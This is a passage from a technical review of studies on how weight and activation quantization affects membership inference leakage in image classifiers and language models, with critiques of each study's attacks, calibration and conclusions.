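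The 2-bit networks in these tests also lost 10 to 11 points of accuracy. At 1.58 bits, AdaRound's accuracy on TinyImageNet fell from 58% to 33%. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by keeping the last layer, which produces the class scores, at 8 bits. AdaRound's accuracy was then 5.6 points below full precision at 1.58 bits and 1.9 points below at 2 bits.

Leakage rose again along with accuracy, so the paper's claim that the change improves performance "without compromising privacy" is too strong. The trade was still a good one, because the 1.58-bit networks with an 8-bit last layer were more accurate and leaked less than the 2-bit networks without one. Higher accuracy therefore does not always mean more leakage, and the choice of which layers to quantize coarsely can matter as much as the average number of bits.

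BRECQ's results varied a lot between runs. Zhang and colleagues quantized CIFAR-100 networks to 1.58 bits 100 times with each method. The AdaRound and OBC networks resembled each other closely, but the BRECQ networks fell into two clusters. One cluster leaked much more and was more accurate, while the other contained the least leaky networks from any method. On CIFAR-10, BRECQ's leakage also varied more than the other methods' did, though less than on CIFAR-100.

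Because the runs form two clusters, an average over a few runs represents neither. A developer who uses BRECQ at this precision would have to run a membership inference attack on the finished network to find out which cluster it belongs to.

With OBC on CIFAR-100, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 followed the same general pattern. Both leakage and accuracy fell at 2 and 1.58 bits, and accuracy fell most sharply for DenseNet121.

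### Quantizing the activations as well

Fu and colleagues tested more methods and attacks, and quantized the activations to the same bit-width as the weights. Three of their six methods quantize the model after training (AdaRound, QDrop and PyTorch's own quantizer), and three do so during training (PACT, HAWQ and BSQ). HAWQ and BSQ can give some layers more bits than others.

The strongest of their six black-box attacks is RMIA, which is related to LiRA but needs less compute. It tests whether the network's output on a record is stronger evidence of membership than its outputs on random records from the population. The table gives RMIA's results at full precision and the range across all six attacks at 4 bits. Texas (hospital records) and Location (places people visited) are tabular datasets, and the researchers used a simple five-layer network for them.

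| Dataset and network | Attack accuracy, full precision | Attack accuracy, 4 bits | Members found at 1% false positives, full precision | Members found at 1% false positives, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 87.1% | 70.2–87.0% | 51.8% | 18.4–50.7% |
| CINIC-10, MobileNetV2 | 77.8% | 53.4–65.8% | 7.8% | 4.4–6.6% |
| Texas | 71.9% | 70.6–71.9% | 10.8% | 8.5–10.4% |
| Location | 74.3% | 66.8–74.4% | 17.5% | 7.8–13.4% |

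On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy was lowest against BSQ and between 81.4% and 87.0% against the other five methods. BSQ also adds a penalty during training that pushes individual bits of the weights to zero, so its lower leakage may not come from the 4-bit grid. On CINIC-10, a ten-class image dataset, RMIA was instead more accurate against BSQ than against any other method.

CINIC-10 is the one case where 4-bit quantization seemed to protect members well. The PyTorch quantizer cut RMIA's accuracy from 77.8% to 53.4%, removing almost nine tenths of its advantage over guessing. But at a 1% false positive rate, the attack still found 4.4% of members, down from 7.8%. Quantization made the network much harder to attack on average but left many of the most exposed members vulnerable.

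The opposite happened on Location, where the same quantizer left RMIA's accuracy unchanged but the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate fell from 17.5% to 12.0%. Fu and colleagues report accuracy in their main text and describe the trends at low false positive rates as similar, but the trends clearly differ in these two cases.

Several of the simpler attacks are ineffective at low false positive rates. C-MIA, which trains a classifier on the probability of the correct class, correctly identified the membership status of 85.2% of CIFAR-100 records at full precision. At a 1% false positive rate, however, it detected only 0.74% of members, less than the 1% expected from random guessing. A further fall in these attacks' detection rates after quantization is therefore weak evidence of improved privacy.

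An attacker who has the weights, for example from extracting the network from a phone, can do better than RMIA. One white-box attack, WB-P, combines the probability of the correct class with the size of the gradient in the last layer. At a 1% false positive rate, it found 82.4% of CIFAR-100 members at full precision and 69% to 81% at 4 bits, except with BSQ, where it found 35.3%.

Fu and colleagues also varied the bit-width on CIFAR-100 and reported the results for WB-P and one black-box attack, SAMIA. Quantizing to 8 bits made virtually no difference to leakage, in line with the earlier study *CompLeak*, which they cite. Quantizing to 4 bits reduced leakage slightly, by an amount that depended on the method. At 2 bits, the attacks performed close to guessing against most of the networks.

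### Overfitting and output distributions

Fu and colleagues compared three properties of the two networks to explain why 4-bit quantization helped on CINIC-10 but barely helped on CIFAR-100. They conclude that lower accuracy does not explain the difference, that less overfitting explains part of it, and that changes in the output distributions explain it fully.

Overfitting, measured as training accuracy minus test accuracy, was nearly the same at 6 bits and above as at full precision. At 4 bits, it fell a lot for MobileNetV2 but little for ResNet-18, and at 2 bits it almost disappeared for both, except with PACT. After quantization to 4 bits, the plotted distributions of prediction uncertainty for members and non-members stayed well apart for ResNet-18 but moved close together for MobileNetV2.

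Two cases can't separate the three explanations, since each would predict what happened. Compared with ResNet-18, the 4-bit MobileNetV2 overfitted less, had more similar outputs for members and non-members, and lost more accuracy with most of the methods. The cases also differ in dataset and architecture. Results for a ResNet-18 on CINIC-10 and a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 would show which of these two differences matters.

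The output distributions are also too close to what the attacks measure to count as a cause. A black-box attack looks for differences between the network's outputs on members and non-members, so it gets worse almost by definition when those outputs become more alike. That doesn't explain why quantization made them more alike. The curves also describe averages, whereas RMIA at a low false positive rate depends on a few records at the extremes.

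Another problem is that Fu and colleagues define utility as accuracy on the training data, whereas users care about accuracy on new data. Suppose a network gets 100% of its training images and 70% of new images right, and quantization lowers these figures to 80% and 69%. The network has lost much of what it memorized and almost none of its usefulness, but by this measure it has lost 20 points of utility. The measure therefore tends to exaggerate how much usefulness is lost in gaining privacy when quantization works as its advocates hope.

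### Two bits in the weights, or everywhere

With QDrop and HAWQ, the 2-bit networks' training accuracy fell to about 1% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CINIC-10, which is chance level for 100 and 10 classes. Here, training accuracy is probably a reliable sign that the networks are unusable, because a network that can't classify its own training images won't classify new ones.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result at 2 bits. On CIFAR-100, BRECQ lost only 0.4 points of test accuracy, and LiRA still identified more than half as many members in AdaRound models as at full precision. Zhang and colleagues left the activations in full precision, so each neuron could still produce many different outputs. Two-bit activations would have limited it to four. They also gave each output channel of a layer its own quantization range, which makes coarse weights more accurate, whereas Fu and colleagues'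 PyTorch quantizer used one range for each weight matrix.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Both report better privacy at 2 bits, but in one the network still works and leaks considerably, while in the other it often leaks nothing because it no longer works. Their results with AdaRound at 4 bits nearly agree. Zhang and colleagues saw no reduction in leakage, while Fu and colleagues saw the share of CIFAR-100 members found by RMIA fall from 51.8% to 44.3%. The rounded activations may explain this small difference.

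The best evidence that quantization can protect training-set members while keeping a network useful comes from networks with 1.58-bit weights and full-precision activations. These networks use less memory, but they do not get the full saving in computation that quantized activations bring.

### Adding quantization to other defences

Some training methods directly target membership inference. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which reduces overfitting. Adversarial regularization trains the network against a simulated attacker. Differentially private training limits each record's influence on the gradients and adds noise to them.

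Fu and colleagues combined each of these with quantization, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table shows the accuracy of C-MIA, which was 85.2% without any defence. The quantized networks used AdaRound.

| Precision | Adversarial regularization | Dropout, 20% | Dropout, 15% | Private training, ε = 5 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.3% | 51.2% | 55.6% | 51.2% | 50.3% |
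| 8 bits | 53.1% | 50.5% | 53.6% | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 4 bits | 51.7% | 50.4% | 53.0% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| 2 bits | 49.8% | 50.4% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 49.5% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that quantization adds little to the protection these defences give, but the defences had already brought the attack close to guessing at full precision, so there was almost no leakage left to remove. The white-box attack they tried was also close to guessing, with an accuracy of at most 53.2% on the defended full-precision networks.

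A stronger attack might have found more leakage. C-MIA could not pick out members at a low false positive rate even without a defence, and the combined tests include neither RMIA nor results at low false positive rates. Dropout of 15% is unlikely to have removed nearly all the leakage from a network whose members RMIA had identified so easily. Until someone repeats the test with an attack on individual records, it remains unclear how much leakage the defences left for quantization to reduce.

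Quantization made the loss of accuracy worse. Among the 4-bit networks, private training protected most consistently but lost the most training accuracy, while 15% dropout lost the least. Fu and colleagues recommend dropout on this basis, but a defence that lets the network memorize more will also tend to have higher training accuracy.

Of the three defences, only private training has a guarantee. The guarantee still holds after rounding that does not use the private data again, because such rounding is post-processing. With HAWQ, the researchers instead continued training the network under quantization, still adding noise. That can also preserve privacy, but the total ε must then cover both rounds of training.

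Duddu and colleagues had earlier compared Gecko, as an alternative, with two of these defences. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, Gecko had 73.5% test accuracy and 51.9% attack accuracy, compared with 71.0% and 51.8% for adversarial regularization and 79.3% and 52.8% for private training. The three look about equally good, but only against a threshold attack, and Gecko offers no guarantee. For the other two architectures, Gecko's attack accuracies in this comparison are a percentage point lower than in the main results.

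### Language models

Measurements on quantized language models from 2025 and 2026 don't yet give a sound estimate of membership leakage at any bit-width, mainly because suitable non-members are hard to find. If the non-members differ from the members in topic or style, an attack can tell the two groups apart without detecting any trace of training.

Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, tested code-completion models from the Pythia, CodeGen and GPT-Neo families. They report that 8-bit quantization significantly reduced membership inference while preserving performance, and that 4-bit quantization also reduced membership inference but reduced performance more. On five Pythia models, code-completion scores fell by at most 1.45% at 8 bits and by 3.15% on average at 4 bits.

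A benefit at 8 bits would matter a great deal because it would come with almost no drawbacks, but it conflicts with the results on images. The choice of test data may have influenced the result. Haque and colleagues used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, after removing non-members that overlapped with the training data. The remaining non-members may have been less typical of the training data than the members were. Haque and colleagues also report that leakage rises with task performance. But they measured both on the same 2,000 samples, half of them from the training data, so a model that had memorized more of its training data would score higher on both.

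Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal*, show how much the choice of non-members matters. They fine-tuned language models on real company emails from Enron mixed with invented emails, which contained random reference and account numbers and were the members to detect. They compared the 16-bit version of a 1-billion-parameter model with a version quantized to 4 bits by AWQ, which protects the weights that respond most strongly to a sample of text.

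The attack in the table, Min-K%, scores a text by its least likely words or word fragments. Its reported AUC is the probability that it ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Non-members | 16 bits | 4 bits (AWQ) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text unlike the training data | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Enron emails not used in training | 0.83 | 0.22 |

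Quantization seems to have almost no effect on the attack with one set of non-members. With the other, the Enron emails, the AUC falls to 0.22, but an attacker who reverses the rule gets 0.78, nearly as high as on the 16-bit model. These figures don't support Kapelinski and Kreutz's conclusion that no usable membership signal remains in this case.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because the members are invented emails from a fixed template and the non-members are other kinds of text. A better control would be unseen emails from the same template, with fresh random numbers. If the attack could still tell these from the members after quantization, the difference would have to come from training.

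Kapelinski and Kreutz also ran LiRA with a single shadow model. Against the Enron emails, it identified no members of either model's training set at a 1% false-positive rate. Yet the 16-bit model could complete about a quarter of the invented emails with the right reference number. An attacker could have identified those emails as members with practically no false positives, so LiRA's failure shows how weak this version of the attack was.

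Experiments that test whether a model reproduces its training data avoid the problem of choosing non-members. They measure a more serious kind of leak, but give only a lower bound on membership leakage, because a model's outputs can reveal that a text was in its training data even when the model cannot reproduce that text.

In Kapelinski and Kreutz's tests, the 1-billion-parameter model reproduced 26.6% of the planted reference numbers at both 16 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, it reproduced 4.0% with Q4_K_M, a common format that needs no sample text, and 0% with AWQ. A 7-billion-parameter model reproduced 30% at 16 bits, 24% with Q4_K_M and 6% with AWQ. Leakage from the larger model therefore differed fourfold between the two 4-bit methods, though its figures come from a single training run.

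A drop in exact reproduction can overstate how much memorised information a model has lost, because the model must get every token of a random number right to reproduce it. At the positions just after the prompt for a planted number, AWQ changed the model's most likely next token 78% of the time, and Q4_K_M changed it 48% of the time. One such change is enough to prevent exact reproduction, even if the model still gives the correct number a probability far above chance.

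In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) ran a similar test on text that Pythia models had memorized during their original training. Each model received the first half of a known passage and had to continue it exactly for 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the share of passages reproduced at full precision that the models still reproduced after quantization. NF4 is a widely used 4-bit format.

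| Model size | 8 bits | 4 bits (NF4) |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 97% | 39% |
| 410 million | 97% | 27% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% | 72% |

At 8 bits, almost all the memorized passages survived, which makes a large privacy gain at that precision less plausible. At 4 bits, the 1-billion-parameter model kept most of its passages. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose only from 7.58 to 7.90. The 410-million-parameter model lost far more passages, but its perplexity rose from 8.88 to 15.35.

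Sasi argues that larger models keep more of what they memorized after quantization, but the middle of the three sizes tested kept the least, and the largest is small by current standards. Kapelinski and Kreutz's results are consistent with Sasi's claim. Their 7-billion-parameter model kept a larger share of its planted numbers than their 1-billion-parameter model with both 4-bit methods.

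## Membership inference adapted to quantized models

A membership inference attack can fail because the network leaks little or because the attacker expects the wrong outputs. If the target is quantized but the attacker's shadow models are not, the attacker learns the behaviour of a different kind of network. A low success rate therefore gives only a lower limit on how much the quantized network leaks.

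### Shifted outputs and old parameters

Suppose a full-precision network's converted confidence, log(p / (1 − p)), averages 6 for members and 3 for non-members, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The best threshold is halfway between the averages, at 4.5. Now suppose quantization lowers both averages by 3. Members then average 3 and non-members 0, so the groups are as far apart as before, but the best threshold is now 1.5.

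| Network and threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision, 4.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Quantized, old threshold of 4.5 | 6.7% | under 0.001% | 53.3% |
| Quantized, new threshold of 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 93.3% |

An attacker who keeps the old threshold does little better than guessing, although the network leaks exactly as much as before.

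Measuring the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate corrects the threshold, because the researcher then sets it using the quantized network's own results. But LiRA can still fail, because it also has to rank different records against each other. If both of a record's bell curves have a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of LiRA's ratio is

score = (μ_in − μ_out) · (x − (μ_in + μ_out) / 2)

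where x is the target's converted confidence, and μ_in and μ_out are the averages over shadow models trained with and without the record. For a record with averages of 6 and 3, a typical member scores 3 × (6 − 4.5) = 4.5. If quantization lowers x to 3 and the attacker keeps the old averages, the score drops to −4.5. An easy image with averages of 6 and 5.8 is affected much less. A typical non-member of this kind drops from −0.02 to about −0.6, so it now ranks far above the exposed member. To catch that member, the attacker would have to flag nearly all the easy non-members too.

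The attacker can avoid this by quantizing the shadow models the same way as the target. With PTQ, the attacker only has to round each shadow model. In the example, the averages become 3 and 0, and the member's score returns to 4.5.

How much an attacker gains by adapting to quantization depends on how far it changes the model's outputs. Fu and colleagues suggest that attackers could calibrate their attacks to the shifts that quantization causes. They also point out that their ResNet-18 behaved almost the same at 6 bits as at full precision, which leaves such an attack little to exploit.

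### The shadow models of Zhang and colleagues

It is unclear whether the strongest evidence that PTQ protects privacy comes from a calibrated attack. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 shadow models to evaluate networks at full precision, 4 bits, 2 bits and 1.58 bits, but they do not say whether they quantized the shadow models too. For their tests on other architectures, they mention quantizing the target but not the shadow models. The paper does not link to code that could settle the question.

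The finding that 4-bit networks leak about as much as full-precision ones holds whether or not the shadow models were quantized, because a miscalibrated attack could only have understated the leakage. The large reductions at lower precision are less certain. At 1.58 bits, for example, the share of CIFAR-100 members identified fell from 37.65% to 0.31%. The lower figure is a fair measure of LiRA's success if the shadow models were quantized. Otherwise, part of the reduction may come from the mismatch between the shadow models and the quantized target, and an adapted attacker might identify many more members. Rounding the same 64 shadow models and repeating the attack would show which is true.

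### A quantizer designed as a defence

For one defence, it is certain that the attacker did not adapt. Famili and Lao (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Quantization Framework for Effective Defense against Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a quantizer whose main purpose is privacy. They aim to reduce overfitting, so that the network's confidence differs less between members and non-members. The method quantizes only the weights, because they expect full-precision activations to help the network generalize. After each training update, it replaces every weight w with

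w_Q = s · (clamp(round(w / s) + z, 0, 2^b + 1) − z)

This is almost the standard quantization formula, and no term in it measures leakage. The unusual part is the zero-point z, which the paper sets to 2 because that value worked well against the attack in its experiments. Taken literally, the formula allows a 4-bit weight to be up to 15 steps above zero but only 2 steps below it, which gives 18 possible values, two more than 4 bits can store. The 2-step limit clips most large negative weights, and this clipping could change the network more than rounding does.

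The attack follows the shadow-model design of Shokri and colleagues. Famili and Lao trained the target on 15,000 images and a shadow model on another 15,000. They quantized the target but kept the shadow model in full precision. The table shows the attack's accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Full precision | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 67.5% | 66.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% |
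| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 56.9% | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 54.9% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

Famili and Lao write that the shadow model "fails to learn the behavior of the quantized model". They treat this as a success of the defence, but an attacker who knew about the defence could run the same published algorithm on the shadow model.

The errors on ResNet-20 resemble those in the Gaussian example. At full precision, the attack flagged almost every member and 65% of non-members. At 4 bits, it flagged 26% of members and 18% of non-members. Both rates would fall like this if the network had become less confident about everything. A wrong threshold probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Famili and Lao also plot the attack's results at every threshold, and for the quantized network these results are close to chance. But the attack's classifier was trained on full-precision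 outputs, so it may have ranked the quantized network's outputs badly at any threshold.

The paper also reports higher attack accuracies for ResNet-20, 72.3% at full precision and 69.5% at 4 bits, a fall of only 3 points instead of 14. Famili and Lao don't explain why the two sets of figures differ. If they measured the higher ones on the shadow model's own data, the attack's accuracy fell 5 points when it moved to the full-precision target and 16 when it moved to the 4-bit one, as one would expect from a mismatch.

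The ResNet-50 results also suggest that low precision was not the main cause. Attack accuracy was lowest at 16 bits, where rounding hardly changes a weight. The lopsided range or differences in training could explain this better. The paper's tables omit the target networks' accuracy, so any loss of accuracy from the defence is unknown.

Famili and Lao report that their method beats DoReFa-Net, an ordinary quantization method, by more than 28% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. This comparison appears to mix two measures, because the 4-bit precision and F1 scores for their method match averages over members and non-members, while those for DoReFa-Net match the scores for members alone. If the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, DoReFa-Net's figures imply an attack accuracy of about 57%, compared with 53.6% for the new method. The new method's advantage would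 then be under 4 percentage points, against an attacker who did not adapt to either method.

### Attacks that include the quantized model

Jin, Lou and Gao published an early study of this kind, *Membership Inference Attacks against Compression Models*, in 2023. Fu and colleagues list it among the attacks tailored to quantized models, which they say reveal new opportunities for attackers but apply only to specific quantization schemes and settings. Zhang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that simple uniform quantization can reduce leakage. Both can be true, since a quantized network may leak less to a standard attack and still give a specialized one something new to use. (Fu and colleagues also list Famili and Lao's paper among the tailored attacks, although it proposes a defence and its shadow model was not quantized.)

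*CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the most detailed results. The attacker sees the class probabilities that a network returns and knows the network's architecture and how the developer compressed it. To calibrate the attack to its target, the attacker trains shadow models on separate data from the same distribution and compresses them in the same way.

The experiments covered 8-bit quantization, pruning (removing small weights) and weight clustering (making groups of weights share one value). They excluded quantization below 8 bits because the standard tools used don't support it and it often reduces accuracy.

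When the attacker had only one network, the 8-bit version leaked about as much as the original. On a VGG16 trained on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, RMIA's accuracy was 66.9% on the original and 66.4% on the 8-bit version. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 3.4% and 3.2% of members, respectively. For most of the other attacks, accuracy also differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between the two versions. Because the attacker had adapted to the quantized network, miscalibration can't have masked a large change in either direction.

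### Comparing two versions

An attacker can learn more from the original and the quantized version together. Providers do offer both. Li and colleagues give the example of MobileNetV2, which is available on Hugging Face in 32-bit and 8-bit versions. Their attack on such a pair works as follows:

1. Train a shadow model in full precision and quantize a copy of it.
2. Run each shadow record through both versions. Sort the original's class probabilities from highest to lowest, and put the quantized version's probabilities in the same order.
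3. Join the two lists, with or without the record's true class, and label the result "member" or "non-member".
4. Train a classifier, such as a random forest, on these examples.
5. Query both versions of the target on the record in question and apply the classifier.

Comparing the outputs of both networks helps because confidence varies mostly with how easy each image is, and an attacker with only one output can't separate this from the effect of training. Suppose converted confidence varies between images with a standard deviation of 3, and training on an image raises it by 1 in the original network and by 1.5 in the quantized version. The best threshold on one network alone would be right only about 57% of the time for the original and 60% for the quantized version. Subtracting the original's confidence from the quantized version's cancels the effect of the image's easiness, which is the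 same in both. The difference averages 0.5 for members and 0 for non-members. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.2, a threshold of 0.25 is right 89% of the time.

The difference between the full-precision and quantized models' outputs can reveal membership only if quantization changes the outputs differently for members and non-members. If training raised confidence on members by the same amount in both models, subtracting one output from the other would cancel that increase.

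The table compares two random forests. One uses the true class and the 8-bit network's output, and the other also uses the original network's output. Each cell gives attack accuracy, then the share of members identified at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Dataset and network | 8-bit version alone | Original and 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, VGG16 | 59.3%, 1.2% | 90.3%, 80.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 60.9%, 3.2% | 97.0%, 62.9% |
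| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 73.3%, 2.2% | 78.4%, 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 61.9%, not given | 62.1%, not given |

The first two results are far worse for privacy than any result from attacks on single networks. On CIFAR-10, however, the second output hardly helped the attack, and on CIFAR-100 the pair attack was more accurate on average but identified fewer members at the low false positive rate.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference between Mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to Mini-ImageNet's greater complexity, but retraining may explain more of the pattern. Li and colleagues made the 8-bit image networks with QAT, which continued to train them on the original training images. The commands in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) train a CIFAR-10 network this way for 30 epochs. Before quantization, the Mini-ImageNet network classified 91.7% of its training images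 correctly and the Tiny-ImageNet network 78.9%, so further training could still raise their confidence on members. The CIFAR-100 network had already reached 100%.

A test with pruning supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues retrained a pruned CIFAR-10 network on only 10% of its training images, the pair attack was right 64.2% of the time on those images and 61.0% on the other training images.

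To check whether any second network would help as much as a compressed one, they also replaced the compressed version with a separately trained full-precision network. Attack accuracy was then at most 72.7% on Mini-ImageNet, so the 8-bit version clearly revealed more. But the separately trained networks had their own random starting points and settings. They did not test the original network after another 30 epochs of training without quantization. If comparing that network with the original revealed as much as the 8-bit version did, the cause would be the extra training and not the lower precision.

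### Pairs made without retraining

Results for language models suggest that PTQ adds much less leakage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and GPT-2 to classify sentence sentiment, then converted them to 8 bits without retraining. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack in each case.

| Model | Original alone | 8-bit version alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 83.7% | 63.8% | 78.8% |
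| GPT-2 | 79.6% | 73.7% | 76.7% |

The pair attack did worse than the best attack on the original alone, so these tests found no extra leakage from the quantized version. This agrees with the post-processing argument that rounding without the training data reveals nothing new to an ideal attacker who has the original weights. The result is not evidence that releasing the quantized version protects anyone, because an attacker with both versions could ignore it. The low figure for the 8-bit BERT is a poor guide to 8-bit quantization in general, because the conversion cut the model's accuracy on members by 33%.

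Li and colleagues recommend PTQ as a simple way to limit the added leakage. They also suggest retraining compressed networks on separate data from the same distribution, and returning only the predicted class, which would hide the probability changes that the pair attack uses.

Differentially private training helped less. With a weak guarantee (ε of about 33), it reduced the share of Mini-ImageNet members that the pair attack identified on a pruned ResNet18 from 40.4% to 10.2%, at a 0.1% false positive rate. Two simpler attacks on the original network alone identified at most 0.7% under the same defence.

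### Several compressed versions

Li and colleagues also gave the attacker eight compressed versions of the Mini-ImageNet network, made by pruning, clustering and quantization. The attack runs the pair classifier on the original and each compressed version, then feeds the eight results and each compressed version's loss on the record into a final classifier. The attack was right 98.8% of the time and identified 95.7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate.

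The attack was much weaker when it used the eight versions without the original. Its accuracy was 71.4%, and it identified 8.8% of members at the same false positive rate. Li and colleagues report a gain of 9.7 points in accuracy over SAMIA, an older attack. RMIA had already reached 67.4% on a single pruned version, so the accuracy gain over the best attack on one network is only 4 points. The gain in members identified is more substantial, from 3.4% to 8.8%.

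Only one of the eight versions was quantized, and it was retrained on the training images during QAT. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much an attacker could learn from 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions of the same network made with PTQ.
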